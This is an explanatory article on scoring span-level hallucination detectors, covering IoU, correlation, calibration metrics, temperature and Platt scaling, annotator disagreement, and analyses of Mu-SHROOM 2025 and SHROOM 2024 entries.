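# Span-level hallucination detection with probability scores: scoring, calibration, and graded against binary labels

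## What a span detector outputs and how its scores are judged

A language model hallucinates when it generates content that the available evidence does not support. The evidence may be a document the model had to summarise, an image it had to describe, or established fact. Some hallucination detectors give one verdict on a whole response, while span-level detectors mark the words or characters that lack support. Many span-level detectors also attach a number between 0 and 1 to each mark. If a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and stands in Paris, a good span-level detector marks only "1899".

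### Evidence, tokens and spans

Whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on the evidence it is checked against, so the same sentence can be a hallucination in one test and not in another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, allow three cases: the evidence supports a statement, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. They also separate faithfulness, which is support from the source the model was given, from factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful. The Mu-SHROOM competition, in which 43 teams tried to find hallucinated spans in 14 languages, judged text against a source. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, told annotators to mark whatever a reference Wikipedia page did not support, though annotators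 could also consult other Wikipedia articles.

Language models read and write tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, so most detectors produce one score per token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The detector takes the question and the response and gives each token a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores where a hallucination is more likely. Tokens that score above a chosen cut-off count as hallucinated. Neighbouring hallucinated tokens form one span, which is then converted back into text. Each token corresponds to a fixed stretch of characters, so its score can be assigned to each of those characters to compare detectors that split the text into different tokens.

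A detector usually outputs each graded span as a start position, an end position and a probability, as in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), one of the Mu-SHROOM entries. When spans overlap, *Ask a Local* (2025), another entry, averages their scores, so a character inside one span scored 0.9 and another scored 0.5 gets 0.7. Some detectors identify the false content first and then locate it, instead of starting from token scores. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) does this and locates the content by searching for the exact string, by asking a language model which words gave rise to a false fact, or by finding the words that the shortest edit into a corrected answer would delete or replace.

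Papers use different rules to convert between character spans and token or word labels, and the choice of rule can determine whether an error is counted. Suppose an annotator marks only the "99" in the wrong year "1899". Min and colleagues label a token hallucinated if it overlaps a marked fragment at all. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels a word hallucinated only if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked span, so "1899", with two of its four characters marked, is not labeled hallucinated. For predictions, *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts a word as hallucinated only if all of its sub-word tokens are.

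Hallucinated tokens are also rare, and they come in runs. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* counted 13,277 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, a corpus of responses that models wrote from supplied source texts. The spans average 9.4 tokens and the corpus has 2.3 million, so roughly one token in twenty is hallucinated. The probability that a token is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous token was hallucinated and 0.006 if it was faithful. This rarity affects almost every metric below. Because hallucinated tokens come in runs, a test set contains far fewer independent errors than hallucinated tokens.

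### What a number on a word can mean

Suppose a detector puts 0.6 on a word. There are at least three things this could mean, and they can vary independently.

The score could estimate the annotator share, the fraction of people who would mark the word. Vázquez and colleagues compute this share for each character by dividing the number of annotators who marked it by the number who read the response. Researchers who want a binary label apply a threshold to the share. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a token counts as hallucinated if at least two of three annotators marked it.

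The score could instead be the chance that the word is false. If a response gives someone's birth year and a register records the true one, the year is either right or wrong, and 0.6 is the detector's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. This chance is often higher when a larger share of annotators mark the word, since people tend to mark false things. But if all three annotators overlook a plausible wrong year, the share is 0 even though the year is certainly false. Annotators may also divide evenly over a phrase like "a leading figure of the period", however much evidence anyone collects.

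On the third reading, a score measures how serious an error is. *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which covers image description models, gives 1 point to a local error that leaves the main scene intact, 2 to a noticeable error that changes part of the scene, and 3 to an error about a central object, count, action or relation. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests models that transcribe Indian prescriptions. It puts invented drugs in the top tier because they can directly harm a patient, and invented administrative details in the bottom tier because they are wrong but not dangerous. An error can therefore be certain without being serious, as when every annotator marks an invented detail about the prescriber.

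*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, uses categories instead of a number to separate disagreement among readers from the severity of a hallucination. "Questionable" content is content that people would disagree on how to classify. "Benign" content is clearly a hallucination, but common sense or world knowledge supports it, and a reader may even welcome it. "Unwanted" content covers all other clear hallucinations. If the three categories were combined into one scale, a 0.5 could mean that half the readers object or that all of them object a little.

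### Comparing one set of marks with another

Once a cut-off has turned scores into marks, we can compare them with a reference by counting characters. Let TP be the number of characters that both the detector and the reference mark, FP the number that only the detector marks, and FN the number that only the reference marks.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the fraction of the detector's marks that are right.
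- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the fraction of the reference's marks that the detector finds.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- IoU (intersection over union) = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

For one pair of sets, F1 and IoU can each be calculated from the other, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.8 is an IoU of 0.67. This conversion doesn't work for averages over many responses. A detector that gets one response exactly right and misses another completely averages 0.5 on both measures, but the formula would convert an F1 of 0.5 to an IoU of 0.33. Published F1 and IoU averages are therefore not interchangeable, and they can rank two detectors differently.

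If neither the detector nor the reference marks anything, IoU is 0 divided by 0, so benchmarks need a convention for responses with no reference spans. For these responses, Mu-SHROOM gives an empty prediction a score of 1 and any other prediction a score of 0.

Exact span F1 reflects how many separate errors the detector has found, which character counts do not. It counts a predicted span as correct only if both ends match the reference exactly. Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient metric, Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the fraction of predicted spans that lie wholly inside some reference span, and its recall is the fraction of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. This suits references with loose boundaries, but the metric needs to be used alongside another because a detector that marks a single character inside every reference span gets a perfect score.

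### Scoring the order

Every measure so far depends on the cut-off. Another family looks only at whether the scores rise where they should.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the paired values lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is 1 when the two lists put the items in the same order, with the same ties. For span detectors, the two lists are usually the detector's scores and the annotator shares for each character of one response. If either list is constant, as the shares are in a clean response, neither correlation is defined, and the benchmark again needs a convention for what score to assign.

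AUROC and AUPRC compare graded scores with binary labels at every cut-off. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the fraction of clean tokens that the detector wrongly marks. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. Researchers often estimate it with average precision. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of hallucinated tokens, which is about 0.05 on data like RAGTruth.

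When hallucinated tokens are rare, a detector can do well on the ROC curve and still have low precision. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are hallucinated and a detector marks 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 clean ones, its recall is 0.8 at a false positive rate of 0.1, which is a respectable point on the ROC curve. But 95 of its 135 marks are wrong, a precision of 30%. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, recommends average precision for rare classes for this reason. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the general rule. It proves that AUPRC is not in general the better way to compare models when positives are rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. The two positions are compatible. AUPRC reflects how many marks are wrong, which matters to anyone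 reading them, but when it is used to choose between detectors on a pooled test set, it may favour one that improves on error-ridden responses over one that improves on nearly clean ones.

### Scoring the probabilities

None of the ranking measures tests calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. For a span detector, it is natural to apply this to the hallucination score itself, so that about 80% of all tokens scored 0.8 should be hallucinated.

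Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far the scores are from being calibrated. Tokens are grouped into bins by score, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and each bin's error is the absolute gap between its average score and its observed frequency of hallucination. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the fraction of tokens in each bin. Guo and colleagues instead bin by confidence in whichever class the model predicts, so a token with a hallucination score of 0.05 counts as a "clean" prediction with confidence 0.95. The two versions can give different values, and when hallucinations are rare, both are averages over mostly easy clean tokens.

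A detector can have a low ECE without distinguishing hallucinated tokens from the rest. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, a detector that assigns every token a probability of 0.05 has an ECE of 0, and one that assigns every token a probability of 0 has an ECE of only 0.05. ECE is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with AUROC or a similar metric.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label. It takes both calibration and discrimination into account, and it needs no bins. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, reports it alongside ECE partly because binning tends to make ECE understate the error. (Dogah sums over all classes, which doubles the figure when there are only two.) The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. The algebra is short.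 If a fraction *q* of annotators would mark a word and the detector says *p*, the expected squared error against one randomly chosen annotator is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second is the annotators' disagreement, which no detector can remove. The Brier score can therefore be used with graded labels as readily as with binary ones.

### Repairing a badly scaled detector

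Three standard methods adjust the scores of a trained detector. Each fits a correction on labelled data held out from training and leaves the detector unchanged. Two transform the logit of the score, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, negative below and positive above.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, and converts the results back to probabilities. A *T* above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Developers usually choose the *T* that makes the held-out labels most probable. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular after finding that it was often the most effective method they tried.

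Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope *a* and adds a bias *b*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case where *b* is 0.

Isotonic regression maps old scores to new ones using the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels, rather than a fixed formula.

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Platt scaling can, because it adds a bias term. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows what this means for small language models that state their confidence in words: if every stated confidence is above one half and fewer than half the answers are right, no temperature can calibrate the model. For one such model, Gemma3-1B, temperature scaling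 reduced the ECE on school science questions from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression did about as well but created ties, reducing the average number of distinct confidence levels across the models and tasks from 20.2 to 5.3. Moving a detector's cut-off afterwards cannot separate words with tied scores.

A token detector can also have the opposite problem, with scores that are consistently too low. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, found their classifier under-confident and lowered the cut-off below 0.5 instead of correcting the scores, and their IoU rose. That is enough for producing spans, but a reader who sees the scores will still see ones that are too low.

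### Calibration when people disagree

Calibration in the frequency sense assumes that each word has one correct label. When annotators disagree, researchers usually treat the majority label as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this approach is flawed in principle. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. An oracle that predicts the exact split of votes on every item always ranks the majority label first, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree. ECE counts this difference as error, giving the oracle a score of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example with a single item.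 If people split 62/25/13 and a model gives the majority label a probability of 0.62, ECE treats the model as underconfident.

Baan and colleagues instead define human calibration: a model is calibrated on an item if the probability it gives each label equals the probability that a person would choose that label. This definition applies to individual items, so it needs no bins. They measure it in three ways. The entropy error compares how undecided the model is with how divided the people are. The ranking score is the fraction of items on which the model ranks the labels in the same order as the human votes. The distribution error, the strictest, is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a word that is either hallucinated or not, this equals |score − share of annotators who marked the word as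 hallucinated|.

Whether a fix improves calibration depends on how calibration is defined. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before matched the votes closely. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a small artificial dataset in which one cluster of points has a 70/30 split of labels. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against labels drawn from the true split from 6.26% to 9.64%. This happened because the majority label is always the same in the divided cluster, so greater confidence in that label always improves the fit.

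Dogah finds a difference in the same direction on real data. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the human votes than temperature scaling fitted to the votes themselves. The gap averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentence pairs. The largest gaps come from models that were right only about half the time on a three-way task, so they deserve little weight. On the other set of sentence pairs, the gaps were still sizeable, from 0.045 to 0.053. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the problem comes from the labels rather than the calibration method. Fixing it may take few annotations, since Tao and colleagues report that fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per item works as well as fitting to the full distribution. These experiments classify whole images and sentence pairs. The same argument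 applies to spans, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

Human calibration also has drawbacks. Baan and colleagues stress that it takes many votes to estimate how people divide. If exactly half of all readers would mark a word, three annotators will be unanimous one time in four, and the recorded share will be 0 or 1. Whether human calibration is suitable also depends on what the score is for, because a perfectly human-calibrated detector assigns 0 to a plausible but wrong year that everyone overlooks.

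### Ten words, worked through

As an example, three annotators mark the hallucinated words in a response of ten words of equal length. All three mark the first word, two mark the second, one marks the third, and nobody marks the other seven. The share of annotators who marked each word is 1 for the first, 2/3 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and 0 for the rest. By majority vote, the first two words are labeled hallucinated.

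A binary system marks the first three words. A majority of annotators marked two of those words and no others, so the system's IoU is 2/3. A graded system gives the first three words scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest 0. It ranks the words exactly as the annotators do, so its Spearman correlation is 1. But none of its scores exceeds 0.5, so at that cut-off it marks nothing and its IoU is 0. The table also includes a system that outputs the share of annotators who marked each word. The calibration figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since ten words are far too few to estimate a frequency.

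| Measure | Binary (1, 1, 1) | Graded (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | Exact shares (1, 2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with the majority, cut-off 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman with the shares | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson with the shares | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Average distance from the shares | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score against the shares | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0 |
| ECE against the majority, ten bins | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

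The binary system distinguishes no degrees but still reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.98, because most of the ordering comes from separating three suspect words from seven clean ones. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about how far people disagree. Average distance and the Brier score rank the first two systems differently, because squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones. Like the oracle, the system that reproduces the shares perfectly has an ECE above 0.

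The graded system fails because its scores are on the wrong scale, which is easy to fix. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a bias of 1 turns its three scores into 0.64, 0.54 and 0.40, which raises the IoU at the same cut-off from 0 to 1. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 on the original scores would have the same effect. Temperature scaling would not help, because it can't move a score across 0.5 and all three scores are below that. The Spearman correlation stays at 1 throughout.

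The Spearman correlation would also stay at 1 if the three scores were 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, or 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, because it doesn't change under any transformation that preserves order. Pearson correlation is a little stricter, but multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. So neither measures calibration in the frequency sense. Because both are computed within one response, they also can't show whether a 0.4 in one response means the same as a 0.4 in the next.

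Vázquez and colleagues describe their Spearman metric as measuring human calibration, a term they cite from Baan and colleagues. Human calibration requires the score to equal the share, but Spearman correlation tests only whether scores and shares rank the same way. This gap appeared in Mu-SHROOM, where one English entry had a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03. For a different competition, on learning from annotator disagreement, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*) chose measures that do depend on scale. They score predicted vote distributions by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, or, for rating scales, by Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far along the scale the misplaced probability would have to move. On the ten words, halving the graded system's scores would leave its Spearman correlation at 1 but raise its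 average distance from the shares from 0.11 to 0.155.

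## Mu-SHROOM 2025: labels made from annotators' votes

Mu-SHROOM followed a 2024 competition, SHROOM, in which detectors judged whole outputs instead of spans. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes its dataset of 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions, all in English. Five annotators read each output and judged, yes or no, whether a reference text supported everything in it. The 42 teams submitted a label and a probability for each output. The organisers ranked the teams by accuracy against the majority vote, and broke ties by the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the proportion of annotators who saw a hallucination. The best accuracy was 0.847 in the track where teams had no access to the model behind each output, and 0.813 in the track where they did.

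Mickus and colleagues asked whether such results would hold for large modern language models and other languages, and whether judgements about sentences could help locate the faulty tokens. The 2025 task took up all three topics. The organisers' web page, Helsinki-NLP's *SHROOM Shared-Task Series on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes*, describes the task as predicting where hallucinations occur and how likely they are. "How likely" is loose wording, because the graded reference labels are the share of annotators who marked the text as hallucinated, not the probability that it is false.

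### The responses and the annotators

Vázquez and colleagues put questions based on Wikipedia pages to 38 language models trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). The responses covered 14 languages. Ten had annotated validation data (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish), and four appeared only in the test (Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi). The 43 teams made 2,618 submissions in total, though many entered only some of the languages.

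For each response, teams received the text, its tokens and the model's logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025, *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The organisers released no labelled training set, only small validation sets, so teams that wanted to train a detector had to find or make examples. Bala and colleagues had ChatGPT write 400. Kobus and colleagues, the Airbus team that entered as ATLANTIS, made about 48,000 in four languages by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer a question from a retrieved text and then insert an error into the answer.

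An inserted error has one known location, so training data made this way contains no words that two annotators marked and a third did not. Anything a detector learns about human disagreement must come from another source, such as its own uncertainty about where the error is. This is a limitation for a task that scores detectors partly on how well they predict disagreement.

At least three annotators checked each response in the competition data against Wikipedia. They were told to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit to make the response correct, so that they wouldn't mark a whole sentence because of one wrong name. A good detector therefore had to do the same, and Kobus and colleagues adjusted their prompts to fit. Stricter rules about following the retrieved text helped the model single out the smallest wrong part. They also tried telling it to mark misspellings, such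 as "Stoveren" for the Dutch town of Staveren, but gave this up because the annotators had often left misspellings unmarked.

### From votes to labels

The organisers turned these marks into two sets of reference labels. A character's graded label is the share of annotators who marked it. Its binary label is "hallucinated" if more than half of them did. With three annotators, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With four, a tie gives a share of 0.5, so the binary label is not "hallucinated".

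In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and stands in Paris", the year should be 1889, so an annotator who follows the instruction literally should mark only one character, the first 9. If one annotator does this, a second marks "1899" and a third marks "in 1899", the wrong digit has a share of 1. The other three digits have 2/3, the word "in" before the year and the space after it have 1/3, and the remaining 45 characters, including the final period, have 0. The majority set is "1899".

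All three annotators agree that only the year is wrong. The shares of 1/3 and 2/3 come entirely from where each one started and ended the marked span. In other responses, the same shares could mean that annotators disagreed about whether a statement was false, and the labels do not distinguish the two cases. The annotator who followed the instruction most literally is outvoted, so a detector that marked only the wrong digit would get an IoU of 0.25 here.

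### The scoring rules

The organisers scored each response by the IoU between the detector's binary marks and the majority set, and by the Spearman correlation between the detector's graded scores and the annotator shares. They averaged each score over all the responses in a language and ranked teams by average IoU, using correlation to break ties. Exact ties in average IoU are very rare, so the correlation hardly affected the ranking.

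Teams could submit binary spans, graded spans or both. If a team sent only binary spans, the scoring program gave every marked character a score of 1 and every other character 0. If a team sent only graded spans, the program marked the characters with scores above 0.5. If a team sent both, the program scored each list separately, even if the two did not match.

For a clean response, an empty prediction gets an IoU of 1 and any other prediction gets 0. If the correlation is undefined, as it can be for a clean response, the program gives 1 when the scores and the shares are both constant and 0 when only one of them is.

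A response can count as clean under IoU but not under correlation. If one of three annotators marks a phrase and the others mark nothing, the majority set is empty but the shares are not constant, so a detector that outputs nothing gets an IoU of 1 and a correlation of 0. A detector can get the same two scores on a response that nobody marked. Many token classifiers give every token a small, slightly different probability. None of these probabilities passes 0.5, so the IoU is 1, but they are not constant, so the correlation is 0. Rounding small scores down to 0 would have fixed the correlation without changing the IoU.

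On the Eiffel Tower sentence, the rules give the following scores. The correlations are rounded to two decimals.

| Detector's output | IoU | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Marks only the wrong digit | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Marks "1899" | 1 | 0.78 |
| Marks "in 1899" | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Scores "1899" at 0.4, and "in" and the space after it at 0.1, no binary list | 0 | 1.00 |
| Marks "1899", with a separate graded list that is empty | 1 | 0 |
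| Scores every character at its annotator share | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows show that a detector with only binary output has to trade IoU against correlation. Marking what the majority marked gives a perfect IoU but a correlation of only 0.78, because the detector treats the word "in", which one annotator marked, like the text that nobody marked. Marking everything that anyone marked raises the correlation to nearly 1 but cuts the IoU by almost half. A detector with graded scores can do well on both metrics by giving "in" a low score that counts towards the correlation but stays below the cut-off. The fourth and fifth rows are extreme cases where a detector does well on one metric and fails completely on the other, and both resemble real entries.

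### Results by language

In Italian, the leading entry had an IoU of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.78. In English, the leading entry had 0.65 and 0.62. In both languages, the detector that best located the majority's spans also produced scores that correlated with the shares, at least within each response.

Vázquez and colleagues note that the amount of hallucination varied between languages, which alone can change the scores. A detector that marks every character of a response gets an IoU equal to the fraction of characters in the majority set, so without any skill it gets 0.5 when that fraction is a half and 0.2 when it is a fifth. The questions, models and annotators also differed between languages, so these figures don't show that detectors understand Italian better than English. A team's rank is a poor guide to its score across languages. ATLANTIS won in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 and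 came third in English with 0.57.

The organisers also found that entries that retrieved text to check the response against scored higher on both IoU and correlation. Entries that relied on prompting a language model had lower correlations than others but not lower IoU.

These comparisons are between teams, and those that built a retrieval system may also have put more work into everything else. Kobus and colleagues controlled for this better by running two of their detectors with and without retrieved Wikipedia text. One was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model they trained on their synthetic errors to label tokens. The other was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they prompted with two examples and did not train further. The table gives the IoU of each.

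| Detector | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, no retrieval | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no retrieval | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with retrieval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Retrieval helped in all eight comparisons, by between 0.05 and 0.19, even though the team had indexed only the English Wikipedia and had to translate the other questions into English first. Gemini gained more than XLM-RoBERTa in three of the four languages, perhaps because its input could hold every passage the search marked as relevant, up to 23, while XLM-RoBERTa's could hold only one. Even a simple rule that marked every word in an English response that did not appear in the retrieved text reached an IoU of 0.36.

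The same experiments support the finding that prompting did not hurt IoU. A much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, which the team trained to edit errors out of answers, matched Gemini's average IoU of 0.54 over the four languages. It did better than Gemini in French (0.63 against 0.50) and worse in Spanish (0.39 against 0.53). These IoU figures don't explain why prompted entries had lower correlations. The likely reason is that a prompted model lists the wrong phrases without giving them scores unless it is asked to. A later section describes how some teams obtained scores.

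Vázquez and colleagues also found that detectors did better on responses where annotators agreed more, but the relationship was only weak to moderate. If disagreement were the main reason a response is hard, the link should be stronger, so much of the difficulty must have other causes, such as whether the detector could find the relevant fact. However, three annotators give only a rough measure of how far people in general would agree, which weakens any correlation. The organisers also scored individual annotators against their colleagues, as the next section describes.

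### A winning entry with a correlation near zero

ATLANTIS ranked first in Spanish with a correlation of 0.01. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the detector found the right text more often than any other system, while its scores had almost no relation to what the annotators marked.

Ordinary binary output cannot explain an average correlation of 0.01 alongside an average IoU of about 0.53. Suppose all the annotators mark the same 20 characters of a 100-character response, and a detector marks 20 characters, 14 of them correctly. Its IoU is 0.54, and if it scores the marked characters 1 and the rest 0, its correlation is about 0.63. A less consistent detector, which got 53% of such responses exactly right and marked 20 wrong characters in each of the others, would have an average IoU of 0.53 and an average correlation of about 0.41. Disagreement among the annotators would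 lower these correlations, but is very unlikely to bring them down to 0.01.

For the same reason, the cause can't be a default score of 1, or any other fixed number, on every marked span, because the scores would still separate marked text from unmarked text. It also can't be that the team sent only binary spans, because the scoring program would have converted them into that same kind of score.

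A graded list that is empty, or that has the same score for every character, would explain the average correlation of 0.01. Such a list gets a correlation of 0 on every response with varying shares and 1 on every response with constant shares, so its average is the fraction of responses with constant shares. An average of 0.01 would mean one such response in every hundred. Responses without hallucinations do seem to have been scarce, since Kobus and colleagues call for further tests on a dataset with a substantial number of them.

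Kobus and colleagues' description of the system fits this explanation. The winning run used Gemini 1.5 Pro with retrieved text. The model returned the hallucinated content in a structured format, and the team's own functions then found the position of each span in the response. The team describes no step that would give a span a probability, and reports results only in IoU. They do not discuss the correlation, so it remains an inference that the graded list was empty or constant. Wrong character positions in only the graded list would also produce a correlation near zero. Either way, the 0.01 probably reflects the submitted file and is very weak evidence about whether Gemini could tell clear errors from doubtful ones.

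### An entry that ranked words well and marked almost nothing

The English entry from HausaNLP (Bala and colleagues) had the opposite result. It ranked 24th on correlation, with a score of 0.42, and 42nd on IoU, with a score of 0.03. The team trained ModernBERT, a text-classification model, on its 400 synthetic examples, then converted the model's output into a list of binary labels and a list of confidence scores.

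Bala and colleagues attribute the low IoU to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries. Boundaries are hard to find, but imprecise ones do not lower IoU this much. If a detector marks a 20-character span ten characters too far to the right, the IoU is still 0.33. For the IoU to fall to 0.03, the mark would have to miss all but one of the 20 characters. The rule that marks every word missing from a retrieved text involves no boundary detection, and it scored more than ten times as high on the same test.

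More likely, the binary list was nearly empty. A submission that marks nothing gets an IoU of 1 where the majority set is empty and 0 everywhere else, so if the majority set was empty in about 3% of the English responses, an empty list would get 0.03. A correlation of 0.42 requires scores that tend to be higher on the text that annotators marked. Both results follow if the model put its scores in roughly the right order but almost all of them fell below the cut-off, as in the fourth row of the Eiffel Tower table. This fault is common in token classifiers trained on little data. Kobus and colleagues had a milder form of it in their classifier and lowered the cut-off.

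Bala and colleagues report a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.43 for their model, and they take the first two to mean that it finds slightly more than half of all hallucinations. A detector with that precision and recall on hallucinated characters could hardly have an IoU of 0.03. The three numbers must be averages of some kind, because the harmonic mean of 0.49 and 0.54 is 0.51, not 0.43. If they are averages over the two classes, hallucinated and clean, a recall of 0.54 is poor. A model that calls every token clean has a recall of 1 on clean tokens and 0 on hallucinated ones, which averages 0.5. In that case, the figures are compatible with a model that marks almost nothing.

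If so, the entry ranked 42nd largely because its cut-off was badly placed. The team could have used the English validation set to choose a lower one, which would probably have raised its IoU a good deal without further training. The entry's correlation of 0.42 is well below the leader's 0.62, and it isn't enough to work out how much the IoU would have risen.

### Why the organisers kept two metrics

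SHROOM had similar results in 2024. In the track without access to the generating models, the team Skoltech had an accuracy of 0.684, slightly below the organisers' baseline of 0.697. Its correlation was 0.674, a little higher than that of the 14th-placed team, which had an accuracy of 0.795. This again looks like a good ordering with a poor cut-off. Another team, CAISA, had an accuracy of 0.677 and a correlation of −0.430. Always answering "not a hallucination" would have given an accuracy of 0.593, so CAISA's labels carried some information. Its scores probably ran in the wrong direction, perhaps because they were probabilities that an output was sound. Reversing them would have changed the correlation to 0.430.

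These were exceptions. Mickus and colleagues found that accuracy and correlation scores were closely related across all teams, with a Spearman correlation of 0.909 in one track and 0.949 in the other. Given this agreement, one might ask why a competition needs both metrics.

Mickus and colleagues originally decided to score probabilities as well as labels because they wanted to know whether hallucination is a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree, and the task had to allow for both. They concluded that it is a matter of degree, because the five annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. They caution that five votes are few and that a larger group might have been less divided. This matters because even if four in five readers would give the same answer on every output, five randomly chosen annotators would still split three to two on 26% of them. The observed splits are therefore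 evidence against the idea that nearly everyone agrees on nearly everything, but they don't show that opinion is close to evenly divided on 30% of outputs.

The split outputs also limit what a binary metric can measure. A system that was right on all the other outputs and guessed at random on these would have an accuracy of about 0.85, and the best team had 0.847. Mickus and colleagues say only that the top scores are consistent with this pattern, since a team could reach the same accuracy in other ways. When a single vote decides the majority, accuracy still counts one answer as right, whereas a correlation with the vote shares treats a three-to-two output as a middling case, which is closer to how the annotators voted.

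Vázquez and colleagues kept both metrics in 2025 for similar reasons, and the case was stronger because they found that annotators often disagreed about which spans to mark. IoU measures whether a detector finds the text that most annotators marked, while correlation measures whether its scores reflect how the annotators were split, which the majority vote discards.

In 2024 each output had one probability, so the organisers computed a single correlation over the whole test set, and a team did well only if its scores were comparable across outputs. In 2025 they computed a separate correlation within each response and averaged the results. This metric gives more detail about position within a response, but it doesn't require scores to be comparable across responses.

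The ATLANTIS and HausaNLP results support the organisers' case less than they appear to. If the explanations above are right, one entry had no usable scores and the other had a bad cut-off, so neither result shows much about how well a detector can predict disagreement. They do show that a ranking by IoU alone can hide both faults. The comparison across many teams is better evidence that the metrics measure different abilities. In that comparison, prompted language models located hallucinations as well as other systems did but were worse at reproducing the gradations in the votes.

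## How far annotators agree on where an error begins and ends

When only a third of annotators mark a piece of text, they may disagree about whether the statement is false, or only about where the mark should start and end. Mu-SHROOM's correlation metric rewards detectors for reproducing the share of annotators in both cases, so it matters how much of the disagreement is about boundaries.

### Agreement by language

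Vázquez and colleagues measured agreement by taking all the text that anyone marked in a response, calculating the fraction of it that each annotator marked, and averaging those fractions over annotators. Agreement on the test sets was 0.49 in English, 0.51 in Spanish and 0.58 in Chinese. In the other languages it ranged from 0.71 in Czech to 0.87 in Italian.

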